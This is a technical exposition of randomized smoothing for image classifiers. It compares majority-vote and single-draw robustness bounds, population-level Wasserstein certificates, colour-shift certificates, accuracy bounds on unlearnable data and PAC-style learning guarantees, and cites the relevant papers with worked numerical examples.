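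If p = 0.9 for every input, every radius is 1.28σ, and a budget of 0.5σ flips the majority vote on 0.5/1.28 = 39.0% of inputs. The table compares this percentage with the bounds for a single draw at the same budget, and does the same for other values of p. Linear classifiers attain the figures in the last two columns.

| p on every input | Single draw, no adversary | Single draw, total variation bound | Single draw, sharper bound | Majority vote |
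|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 39.7% | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 29.7% | 26.6% | 39.0% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 20.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 19.8% | 10.4% | 16.2% |

The vote makes no mistakes on clean inputs in any of these cases, yet it has the highest worst-case error in every row. Moving an input just past the boundary makes the vote wrong every time, while a single draw there is still right about half the time. To do more harm to the single draw, the adversary has to move the input further. For small budgets the ranking reverses. With p = 0.9, the vote has the lower worst-case error for budgets below about 0.22σ, because the single draw already has an error of 10% on clean inputs.

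### What it costs to measure the radii

Kumar and colleagues can certify a whole population with about as many noisy copies as Cohen and colleagues use for a single input, which is 100,000. Processing that many copies took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. The majority-vote bound requires this for every image in a test sample, and it must also allow for the difference between the sample and the population.

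Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if the base classifier is right on all 100,000 copies, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, so no certified radius exceeds about 3.8σ. The majority-vote bound computed from these radii is therefore at least ε/(3.8σ). For a budget of ε = 0.5σ, this minimum is 13%, even for a classifier that no attack could fool.

Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when no label wins clearly among the sampled copies, and they point out that an adversary can force abstentions by moving inputs to where the vote is nearly tied. If an abstention counts as a mistake, the adversary can succeed with moves shorter than R. For example, if the procedure reliably answers only when the base classifier is right at least 60% of the time, the radius shrinks by σΦ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25σ. In the example with p = 0.9, the share of inputs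 on which the adversary can cause a mistake then rises from 39.0% to 48.6%.

### At most twice the single-draw error

A cheaper bound comes from comparing the two classifiers at the same perturbed input. If the vote is wrong there, the right label has at most half of the probability under the noise, so a single draw errs at least half the time. Averaging over the perturbed distribution gives

majority-vote error ≤ 2 × single-draw error.

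This holds for any number of labels and any attack, so doubling a bound on the single draw's error gives a bound on the vote's error. One noisy copy of each test input is enough to estimate this bound. In the running example, the bound under attack is twice 15.5%, or 31.0%, close to the vote's true error of 28.3%. Without an adversary, the bound is twice 8.0%, or 16.0%, but the vote makes no mistakes.

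The argument applies Markov's inequality and comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of weighted votes among many classifiers. Here each voter is the base classifier with one fixed draw of noise. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) credits the argument to John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor in 2002. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves the same factor of two for votes on randomly perturbed inputs, including a version that counts a mistake if any of several sampled perturbations causes it.

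The factor of two cannot be smaller in general. In a two-label problem, if the base classifier is right 49% of the time on every input, the single-draw error is 51% and the vote is always wrong. But *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) warns that the factor can mislead, because it makes a vote look weak whenever the individual voters are weak. With p = 0.6 on every clean input, doubling the 40% single-draw error gives an upper bound of 80% on the vote's error, even though the vote is always right.

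### Do tighter pointwise certificates help?

Real networks are not linear, so a certificate that assumes a flat boundary can greatly understate their robustness. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues studied this for noise spread uniformly over a ball in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022). With a sharp, cone-shaped boundary in many dimensions, a certificate based on p alone can give a lower bound near 0 when the true probability of a right answer after the attack is near 1. On CIFAR-10, a simple test showed that the certificate was not the best possible for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

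One proposed remedy is to measure the base classifier under several kinds of noise while still classifying with the original noise, so clean accuracy does not suffer. In principle, this can get arbitrarily close to the best possible certificate, but the number of noise distributions in the proof grows exponentially with the dimension.

Any larger valid radius lowers the majority-vote population bound, because that bound depends only on the radius. The single-draw bound requires a limit on the error at every distance, because a W_1 adversary may move some inputs by 2σ or 3σ and leave the rest unchanged.

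*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) obtains larger radii for networks whose scores change by at most L per unit of distance. The method averages the network's scores for each label instead of counting votes, so the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L rather than a sudden jump from 0 to 1. The radii grow most for inputs on which the network is unsure, and the gain shrinks for confident predictions or large σ.

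The corresponding single-draw classifier adds noise once and picks a label at random according to the network's scores. The ramp limits how fast its error can grow to

L × (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1)

per unit of distance, and if L holds everywhere, multiplying this by ε gives a population bound. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values Delattre and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the limit is 2.81, compared with 0.399/σ = 3.32 without the assumption. With σ = 0.5, it falls only from 0.798 to 0.790.

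It is hard to find an L that is certain to hold. For ResNet-110, a standard image network, trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated a constant of 19 near typical inputs, while multiplying the layers' constants gave 9.7 billion. The estimate comes from a search that can miss steeper places, so they present the resulting accuracies as approximations, not guarantees. The gap is much smaller for LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, where the estimate is 4.8 and the guaranteed value is 6. Using the guaranteed 6 with σ = 0.12 still lowers the limit to 3.08.

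Delattre and colleagues also improve the statistics, and this gain does carry over to the majority-vote bound. Using the runner-up's probability gives a larger radius, but the usual method divides the allowed risk of error among all the labels, which shrinks the radius when there are many, such as ImageNet's 1,000. They merge the unlikely labels so that the risk is divided among only three to five groups, without any extra runs of the network.

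*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some of the noisy copies and vote only on the rest. A copy might be discarded because it falls outside the range of possible inputs or because the network is not confident about it. If the set of acceptable values is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, Cohen and colleagues' formula still holds with p measured among the remaining copies. The formula holds for every event and every distance, so both population bounds also hold for a single-draw classifier that redraws the noise until it gets an acceptable value.

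With other sets, the usual radius can be wrong. In one of Khilji and colleagues' examples, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system discards noisy values between −1 and 1, gives those below −1 the first label, and gives those above 1 the second. At x = −0.1, the first label wins with 57.6% of the remaining values. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the vote changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The single-draw bound fails too. If the first label is correct, moving the input from −0.1 to 0.01 raises the error by 8.3 points, almost twice the 4.4 points the total variation bound would allow for ordinary Gaussian noise.

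Khilji and colleagues repair the certificate by counting the discarded copies in the total. The first label then has a probability of 18.4% and the second 13.6%, and the formula for a winner and a runner-up gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The corrected radii are valid for the majority-vote population bound, but they are often smaller than the original ones, which makes the bound weaker.

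## Population certificates measured on image classifiers

The single-draw certificate requires measuring only the noisy classifier's accuracy on clean data. Kumar and colleagues classify one noisy copy of each test image and use the number of correct answers to compute a 99.9% lower confidence limit on this accuracy. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the accuracy at which a count at least this high would have only a 0.1% chance. If 8,000 of 10,000 answers are correct, the limit is 78.7%. With σ = 0.5 and a W_1 budget of 0.1, the theorem limits the loss to 8.0 points, so accuracy under attack is at least 70.7%. The same count can be used for every budget, because only the amount subtracted changes.

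The 99.9% confidence applies to one network and one σ. Someone who computes certificates for three values of σ and keeps the best can claim only 99.7% confidence.

A certificate from 100,000 noisy samples took about 25 seconds for each model. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one by one would take about 42 hours. Because of this cost, researchers usually test majority-vote certificates on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*

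Extra noisy copies of the same images cannot replace extra images. With 10,000 test images, 100,000 samples include about ten copies of each image, and the Clopper–Pearson method treats them all as independent. At a measured accuracy of 80%, it gives a lower limit of 79.6%. But if the network tends to get all ten copies of an image right or all ten wrong, the extra copies add almost no information about the population, and the limit should be near 78.7%. The difference is small here but grows as the test set shrinks.

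### Attacks on CIFAR-10 networks

For their adversarial experiments, Kumar and colleagues used ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with the same σ in training and testing. They compared the certificates with the accuracy of an undefended network under attack.

The attacker runs the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, and applies the perturbation only if its length is below a cut-off t. Skipping the other images leaves more of the budget for those that need smaller changes. This is the smallest-margins-first rule, with the lengths found by the search in place of the true margins. Varying t gives the accuracy at different budgets.

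The average perturbation length on the test images only estimates the population average, so Kumar and colleagues replace it with a 99% upper limit from Hoeffding's inequality. For 10,000 images, this adds about 0.015t. The change slightly favours the undefended network because it probably overstates the attack's budget.

This compares a lower bound on the defended classifier's accuracy with an upper bound on the undefended one's, since a better attack could only reduce the undefended accuracy. Where the certificate is higher, the defence helps against the worst W_1 attack, with the stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues found that the certificate was much higher on CIFAR-10.

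They also tried an attack whose budget is known in advance. It perturbs every image that needs a change of at most t, and perturbs an image that needs a larger change m with probability t/m, so the expected change is at most t for every image. In the running example, with a budget of 0.1, this attack causes an error of 16.9%, compared with 28.3% for the best attack, because it uses as much of the budget on inputs far from the boundary as on those close to it.

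Attacking the smoothed classifier is harder because a longer perturbation only makes an error more likely, and no length separates success from failure. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran projected gradient descent at 16 lengths, from 1/8 to 2, using 128 noise draws to compute each gradient. They estimated the rise in error at each length from 100 noise draws and chose the longest perturbation whose rise in error per unit of distance exceeded a threshold. They then measured accuracy with 100 fresh draws, so that chance variation in the draws used to choose the attack could not distort the result. They ran the test on a tenth of each dataset.

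This rule wastes some of the budget. Suppose the base classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies of an image, its boundary is flat, and the threshold is 0.3 per σ of distance. The rule gives a move of 2.77σ. The dual formula, with 0.3 as its multiplier, gives 2.04σ, because the remaining 0.73σ raises the error by an average of only 0.21 per σ. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the worst attack, and the certificate is a lower limit. The gap between them comes from both the weakness of the attack and the slack in the total variation bound.

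*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* lists the share of CIFAR-10 images that the majority vote classifies correctly at each certified radius, for ResNet-110 with σ = 0.5. A certified radius of R implies that the base classifier is right on at least a fraction Φ(R/σ) of an image's noisy copies, so the list yields bounds for both the majority vote and the base classifier. The table rounds every radius down to the nearest listed value and does not correct for the limited number of images.

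| W_1 budget | Accuracy of a single draw, at least | Accuracy of the majority vote, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 63.7% |
| 0.01 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.05 | 48.1% | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | 44.1% | 30.4% |

The vote starts about 12 points ahead but falls behind before the budget reaches 0.02. Many images have small certified radii, so the adversary can flip their votes using little of the budget.

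### Colour, hue and brightness

Changing the colours of a photograph can move it far in pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 green values. If all of them are 0.5, halving them moves the image by 0.25 × √1024 = 8, which is 16σ when σ = 0.5. Pixel noise offers no protection at that distance. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance in the parameters of the colour change and adding noise to those parameters instead of the pixels.

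A colour shift θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B) multiplies an image's red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. Shifting by θ₁ and then by θ₂ is the same as shifting by θ₁ + θ₂, so if Gaussian noise is added to the shift parameters, shifting the image by θ first only moves the centre of the noise by θ. The theorem then applies with the length of θ as the distance between the original and shifted images. If no colour shift turns one image into another, their distance is infinite.

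Halving the green values is now usually a move of length 1. One experiment used σ = 10, for which a budget of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4.0 points. This noise is extreme because the strongest colour channel receives on average about 8.5 more doublings than the next, so the network's input is often little more than one channel.

Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing one channel at random, scaling its largest value to 1 and setting the other two to zero. A colour shift multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes. The noisy versions of the original and shifted images therefore have the same distribution, so their total variation distance is zero and nothing has to be subtracted from the accuracy. The certified accuracy was 87.1% for every budget.

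The same argument applies to hue shifts, which rotate every pixel's hue by the same angle around the colour circle. If the defender adds a random rotation drawn uniformly from the full circle, the total rotation is uniform whatever rotation the adversary chose. The network trained on rotations of up to 180° in either direction had a certified accuracy of 87.9%, again for every budget. The only drawback of these certificates is lower clean accuracy, since the network has to classify images without their original hue or without two of the colour channels.

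These bounds do not depend on the budget because the adversary can make only changes that the randomisation erases. The guarantee does not cover changes to the hue of individual pixels. A defender could also erase colour shifts without randomness by dividing each channel by its largest value, which would keep all three channels.

The certificate for brightness and saturation shifts does depend on the budget. Kumar and colleagues draw the two parameters uniformly from [0, a] and measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes in them, so a budget of ε can lower accuracy by at most ε/a. With a = 12, the value in one comparison, a budget of 1 can lower it by at most 8.3 percentage points.

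In that comparison, the certificates were often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network. For small shifts, they came fairly close to the accuracy of a network trained on such changes, and for hue the two almost coincided. The comparison puts the certificates at a disadvantage, because they cover the worst shift within the budget, while the networks were measured on random shifts. A smaller ResNet-20 trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) showed similar trends. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed formulas of this kind may not capture more complex changes, such as weather or facial expressions.

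### From poisoned to clean accuracy

Because the theorem bounds the difference in accuracy between two distributions, accuracy measured on altered data also gives a bound for clean data. Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publisher perturbs every image so that a network trained on them does well on other perturbed images but badly on clean ones. People might do this to keep their photographs from being useful as training data. A dishonest seller might do it to make a useless classifier look good on the validation data supplied with it.

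Suppose a buyer trains a network on such images and classifies with noise of σ = 0.4. If the network's accuracy on poisoned validation images is 70% and the publisher moved each image by at most 0.25, its accuracy on clean images is at least 70 − 24.5 = 45.5%, before allowing for sampling error. This bound holds however the network was trained, because the theorem applies to any base classifier.

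The validation images must be independent of each other and of the training. The original method for making unlearnable data does not ensure this, because it adjusts all the perturbations together with a helper network. Kumar and colleagues instead trained the helper on 20,000 separate CIFAR-10 images, then froze it. They used it to perturb 20,000 training images and 10,000 validation images one at a time, and kept the 10,000 clean test images apart. They compare this to a camera that makes each photograph unlearnable as it is taken, using only a fixed network.

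The modified poisoning still gave an undefended network high validation accuracy and low test accuracy. With noise, the two accuracies stayed close even for large perturbations, including when the poisoner accounted for the noise by averaging the loss over eight draws. However, Kumar and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell substantially. The bound stops a poisoner with a small budget from combining high validation accuracy with very low clean accuracy, but not from making both low, although the buyer would then see that something was wrong.

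### How much accuracy the noise costs

Cohen and colleagues' majority vote on ImageNet classified 67% of clean test images correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. If a single draw had the same accuracies, the population certificates would be as follows.

| W_1 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.25 | 28.7% | 37.3% | 34.1% |
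| 0.5 | 0% | 18.7% | 24.3% |

As the budget grows, the best σ rises and even the best certificate falls quickly. All these budgets are small for an image with 150,528 pixel values, since changing every value by 0.001 moves the image by 0.39.

The problem is worse if the adversary's limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ distance. A change of ε in each of d values has Euclidean length ε√d, so Gaussian noise must grow in proportion to √d to give the same protection. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no other noise distribution avoids this. Their result covers every ℓ_p distance with p > 2, where the ℓ_p length of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes in pixel values. If noise η protects every base classifier against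 changes of size ε, then for 99% of the pixel values

E[η_i²] is at least of order d^(1−2/p) ε² (1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is the lead of the most probable label over the runner-up. For p = 2 the power of d would be zero, which fits the fact that the Euclidean bound does not depend on the number of pixels. For ℓ∞ the power is 1. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the minimum standard deviation of the noise is 7 times as large for the same ε and δ. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually drowns the picture.

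The same limit applies to the single-draw certificate. If a shift of ε changes the probability of every label by at most δ/2, a label that leads by more than δ stays ahead, so noise that gives a good total variation bound also preserves the result of the vote. A W_1 budget does not help either, because a W_1 adversary can always do what a pointwise adversary can. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d, even for p > 2. The colour certificates avoid this limit only because a colour shift has three parameters, however many pixels it changes.

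### Cheaper certificates for single inputs

A population certificate takes little compute but does not identify which answers to trust. The low-compute test from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* is a compromise. It either approves an input's label or abstains. An adversary who may move every input by up to r can make the test approve a label that the attack has changed on at most 5% of inputs, on average.

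The test adds noise once and checks whether the network's score for the label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the full majority-vote certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail the full certificate can lead to wrong approvals, so the defender chooses the lowest threshold at which noisy copies of those images pass less often than a set limit. The limit must be below 5% because the adversary can make approval more likely. With σ = 0.5, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 1.6% for r = 0.25 and 0.41% for r = 0.5. Stricter limits require more images, and the test approves nothing with fewer than 62 images for r = 0.25 or 244 for r = 0.5.

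On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the full certificate passed 70.1% of images and needed 2,000 runs of the network per image. The faster test passed 56.1% and needed 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label by vote. Sending the images it rejected to the full certificate raised the share that passed to 72.4%, but also raised the average number of runs to 829 per image.

The 5% limit is an average over images, and some classes have higher error rates than others. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.12, about 6% of all approvals were wrong by the standard of the full certificate, compared with about 12% for cats and deer.

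Unlike the population certificate, this guarantee assumes a pointwise adversary. It is weaker against a W_1 adversary, which with a budget of ε can move at most a share ε/r of inputs further than r. Wrong approvals then affect at most 5% + ε/r of inputs, or 25% for ε = 0.05 and r = 0.25. The calibration images need no labels because the guarantee covers whether the predicted label stays the same, not whether it is correct.

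### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make models secure and may create a false sense of security. They stress that a certified radius gives the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive a certificate for its wrong label. An attacker who sees the radii also learns where not to look for adversarial examples.

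Neither objection applies directly to population certificates, which bound the rate of correct answers on attacked inputs and give one figure for the whole population instead of a radius for each input. But a defender cannot use them to tell whether a particular input has been attacked.

The objection that attackers need not be limited by the certificate's distance measure does carry over. For example, a small rotation of an image can be a large change in Euclidean distance. Mangal and colleagues respond to such criticism by calling resistance to small ℓ_p changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that formal guarantees end the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defences, though they concede that certified defences are not widely used. The minimum-requirement argument is convincing, but it only supports using certificates to rule out models that fail,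 since meeting a minimum requirement is not enough to make a model trustworthy.

Population certificates have a further weakness, because a classifier can fail on an entire small class while its average error stays low. Suppose 2% of the images are stop signs, σ = 0.5 and the W_1 budget is 0.1. An adversary who attacks only the stop signs can move each of them by 5, or 10σ, where the noise gives no useful protection. The classifier could then miss every stop sign while its overall error rose by at most 2 points, within the 8.0 that the certificate allows. A separate certificate for stop signs would help only if the adversary had a separate, smaller budget for them.

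## Learning guarantees from noisy training data

A population certificate needs labelled inputs that the network did not train on, but learning theory can give a guarantee from the training data alone. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari, Blum, Dan and Jain, preprint June 2024, AISTATS 2025) proves such a guarantee for Gaussian smoothing. If a classifier makes few mistakes on noisy copies of enough training inputs, it also makes few mistakes on new inputs that an adversary has moved slightly before the defender adds noise.

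### The worst distribution for each input

Ahmadi and colleagues give every input x a set U(x) of distributions. The adversary picks one distribution u from this set, and the classifier h receives a random draw z from u. The distributional adversarial loss is

E [ max over u in U(x) of P(h(z) ≠ y) ], with z drawn from u and (x, y) drawn from D.

If each u puts all its probability on one point within r of x, this is the usual expected adversarial error under a pointwise adversary.

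In this loss, the adversary chooses a perturbation separately for each input and cannot move one input less in order to move another further. Despite its name, it is therefore not the loss under a distributional adversary in the sense used so far. In the running example with σ = 0.5, noise alone causes an error of 8.0%. An adversary that may move every input by up to 0.1 raises the error to 10.1%, while one with a W_1 budget of 0.1 for the whole population raises it to 15.5%. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* also distinguishes perturbing each example independently from perturbing the whole training set jointly.

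Neither the preprint nor the 2025 abstract mentions Wasserstein distance. The abstract contrasts the new loss with earlier work in which the adversary picks from a set of points.

### One Gaussian represents the rest

For Gaussian smoothing, U(x) contains the Gaussian N(x′, σ²I) for every x′ within r of x. The loss is then the single-draw classifier's expected adversarial error under a pointwise adversary.

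The Wasserstein distance between N(x, σ²I) and N(x′, σ²I) is ‖x − x′‖ under W_1, W_2 and W_∞. Shifting every point by x′ − x turns the first distribution into the second, so the distance is at most ‖x − x′‖. Any other way of moving the first onto the second has the same average displacement, x′ − x, so points must move at least ‖x − x′‖ on average. U(x) therefore contains all Gaussians with covariance σ²I within Wasserstein distance r of N(x, σ²I).

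It excludes the other distributions within that distance, as the guarantee requires. Some of them, such as the rounded noisy values in the earlier example, have a total variation distance of 1 from the Gaussian at x.

U(x) is infinite, but training needs only the Gaussian at x, because every other member is within a total variation distance of 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 of it. Suppose the training set has n labelled inputs with m noisy copies of each. If n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class from which training chooses satisfies

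expected adversarial error ≤ error on the noisy training copies + (2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1) + α,

where α is the estimation error, an allowance for the difference between the sample and the population. With a training error of 8%, σ = 0.5, r = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 21%.

The bound that Ahmadi and colleagues state for smoothing has no term for training error, so it applies only when that error is zero. Their general theorem for classifiers that make mistakes includes the term. The general theorem is the relevant one for Gaussian noise, which can move an input of either class anywhere. No classifier can therefore be right on all noisy inputs from two classes, and a large enough training set will contain some that it gets wrong.

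The smoothed classifier is defined as a majority vote, but the displayed bound applies to a single draw of noise. The vote's error can be up to twice as large, so the guarantee for the vote in the example is only about 42%.

The guarantee also holds against a W_1 adversary with a budget of r. Kumar and colleagues' theorem uses the same baseline, the error on noisy clean inputs, and limits the rise in error above it by the same total variation term. Ahmadi and colleagues' argument bounds this baseline by the training error plus α. The inequality above therefore holds for the stronger adversary, without extra data or an additional term.

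### How many examples?

The required numbers depend on the VC dimension v of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. The sample sizes are of the order of

n = (1/α²) × [ v log(mk/α) + log(1/δ) ] and m = (1/α²) × log(1/α),

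where k is the number of representative distributions per input, which is 1 for Gaussian smoothing.

For α = 0.05 and a VC dimension of one million, m is 400 × 3.0 ≈ 1,200 and n is 400 × 1,000,000 × 10.1 ≈ 4 billion, so the training set would contain almost 5 trillion noisy copies. These figures leave out constant factors. Including the constants from the proof raises m to about 106,000 and n to about 130 billion.

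Repeated draws are necessary when the adversary can choose among several distributions. Suppose there are ten and the classifier errs 10% of the time on each, so the true loss is 10%. With one draw from each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, so the loss measured in training would be far too high. With 1,200 draws from each, the measured loss would be about 11%.

Gaussian smoothing has only one representative, so there is no maximum to overestimate. The pairs (x + η, y) are independent draws from a single distribution, and the standard VC bound applies with one noisy copy per input. This bound doesn't have the logarithm that multiplies v, which reduces n to about 400 million before constant factors are included. The guarantee for Gaussian smoothing therefore combines the standard bound on noisy data with the total variation step.

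The more general theorem also covers defences that round pixel values to a short list of allowed values, so that the adversary can produce only a finite number, k, of versions of each image. The number of training examples needed grows only with log k, but k can be enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can end up at either of two allowed values, k = 2^3072 and log k ≈ 2,129. The formula then gives roughly 200 times as many examples as for k = 1, and computing the training loss would mean checking 2^3072 versions of each image.

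Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a set of k representatives that covers every allowed distribution, meaning that the distribution's probability density at each point is no higher than the highest density among the representatives. No finite list of Gaussians with the same spread can cover all of U(x), because any Gaussian left off the list is denser at its own centre than every Gaussian on it. The error on a covered distribution can also be up to k times the highest error on the representatives. If a classifier errs on 10% of draws from each of two representatives, in separate regions, a distribution covered by the pair can include both regions and have an error of 20%. With a training error of e, the bound should therefore be k(e + α). The preprint gives e + kα, which is too low in this example when α is small.

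### Why a fresh sample helps

The proof must rule out a classifier that does well on the training data by luck. Checking classifiers one at a time is impossible if the class is infinite, so Ahmadi and colleagues adapt a method Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. They imagine a second sample of n inputs, with m noisy copies of each.

Suppose the training sample is misleading, meaning that some classifier's training loss differs from its true loss by at least α. With probability at least 2/5, that classifier's loss on the fresh sample is within α/2 of its true loss, in which case its losses on the two samples differ by at least α/2. The probability of a misleading training sample is therefore at most 5/2 times the probability that some classifier's losses on the two samples differ by at least α/2.

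The problem no longer involves the true distribution. One can draw all 2n inputs first, pair them, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which input goes into which sample. An input's noisy copies stay with it, because they are not independent of one another. For a fixed classifier, each toss moves the difference between the two total losses up or down by at most 1. The chance that n tosses produce a difference of αn/2 or more is at most 2exp(−α²n/8).

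Only the labels on the noisy copies matter, so two classifiers that agree on all of them count as one. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eN/v)^v different labellings of N points, when N is at least v. For straight lines in a plane (v = 3) and 100 points, this is about 744,000, compared with 2^100 ≈ 10^30 possible labellings. The argument here uses N = 2nmk. Multiplying the maximum number of labellings by the chance of a large difference for each one, and requiring the result to be small, gives the formula for n.

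The total variation term comes from the same step as in Kumar and colleagues' proof, applied to each input separately.

### What the theorem means for neural networks

The guarantee is uninformative for a neural network trained on a normal amount of data. A deep network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters, so a VC dimension of one million is modest. With α = 0.05 and k = 1, and ignoring constants, the formula implies that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough only for a VC dimension of up to about 12. Even a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels, which has a VC dimension of 3,073, would need about 12 million images.

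Networks trained on noisy images may in practice do much better on new images than the theorem guarantees. The theorem has to hold for every data distribution and every classifier in the class, including networks that have memorised their training images. It cannot show that trained networks do better, because it uses no information about the training method or the structure of the data.

Bounding the noisy error takes far fewer labelled inputs if they are held out from training. For one fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1,400 of them, with one noise draw each, to bound the error to within 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. The certificates of Kumar and colleagues rely on this kind of held-out estimate.

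The theorem justifies a training method before anyone has trained a network. The learner only has to minimise the error on clean inputs with added noise, and never has to search for adversarial perturbations. Ahmadi and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, who showed that if the sets of allowed perturbations are arbitrary, there are classes with finite VC dimension for which every learner that must choose a classifier from the class fails.

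But the classifier with the lowest noisy training error may not be the most robust one. Its adversarial error is only guaranteed to be within 2α plus the total variation term of the lowest achievable. More data shrinks α but not the total variation term, so at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the bound on this gap is still 19.7 points with unlimited data.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* gives one of the learning guarantees for training against a population-wide Wasserstein budget. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) builds an allowance for statistical error into the set of distributions that the adversary may choose during training. With high probability, the worst training loss over this set is an upper bound on the adversarial test loss. This aims to reduce robust overfitting, in which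 a network keeps improving on attacked training data while getting worse on attacked test data.

### Fixing the noise in advance

Ahmadi and colleagues also remove the randomness from smoothing by drawing t noise vectors once and reusing them for every input. The new classifier adds each vector to the input and returns the base classifier's most common prediction.

An attacker could learn the stored noise. A single stored vector gives no more protection than using no noise, because it only shifts the base classifier's decision boundary by a known amount. With enough vectors, the vote can be right at every input the attacker might choose, so knowing the vectors does not help the attacker.

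The theorem makes this precise for a pointwise adversary who chooses x′ from a finite set A(x). Pick a number κ between 0 and 1/2, and call an input weak if the adversary can push the single-draw error on it to 1/2 − κ or more. With

t = (100/κ²) × log(|A(x)|/δ)

stored vectors, the vote's expected adversarial error is at most the share of weak inputs plus δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of vectors. By Markov's inequality, the share of weak inputs is at most 2/(1 − 2κ) times the single-draw classifier's expected adversarial error.

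The proof starts with a fixed input that is not weak and one possible x′. Each stored vector gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2 − κ, so the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2κ²t). Multiplying by the number of possible x′ bounds the chance that the vote fails at any of them. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 460 vectors are enough for a single x′.

Protecting every x′ at once takes many more runs of the network. A CIFAR-10 image with 256 levels per value has 256^3072 possible versions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 17,000. If A(x) contains them all, the formula gives t ≈ 170 million. The formula's constant of 100 is larger than necessary, and the proof still works with t ≈ 850,000. Even then, classifying one image would take 850,000 runs, more than eight times as many as Cohen and colleagues used to certify one.

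A smaller κ gives a better bound but requires more stored vectors. If the single-draw error under attack is 15%, κ = 0.1 limits the vote's error to 38.5%. With κ = 0.01 the limit is 31.6%, but the proof then needs about 85 million stored vectors. If pixel values can vary continuously, A(x) is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

When the count includes every possible image, the same argument also covers a W_1 adversary. With high probability, the stored vote is right at every image where a single draw errs with probability below 1/2 − κ, so its error under any attack is at most 2/(1 − 2κ) times the single-draw error under that attack. But the stored vote is still a majority vote, so it gives a linear classifier almost no protection.

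A second theorem shows how to make certified radii deterministic: store the random numbers for t runs of the certification procedure and return the median radius. If the radius from each run is usually within a certain percentage of the true radius, the median is too, on almost all inputs.

### An experiment with random filters

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea of fixing randomness on a different defence, random projection filters, which Dong and Xu introduced in 2023. This defence replaces some of a network's filters, the small grids of weights that scan an image for patterns, with random ones that training does not adjust. It adds no noise to the image. The original version draws new random filters for each training example and again when the network classifies. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained 11 networks separately, each with random filters chosen once, and combined their predictions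 by vote.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with random weights in three quarters of its first-layer filters. Training included pointwise attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and the tests used the same limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes a single gradient step.

| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | One network, 30 votes with fresh filters |
|---|---|---|
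| Clean images | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
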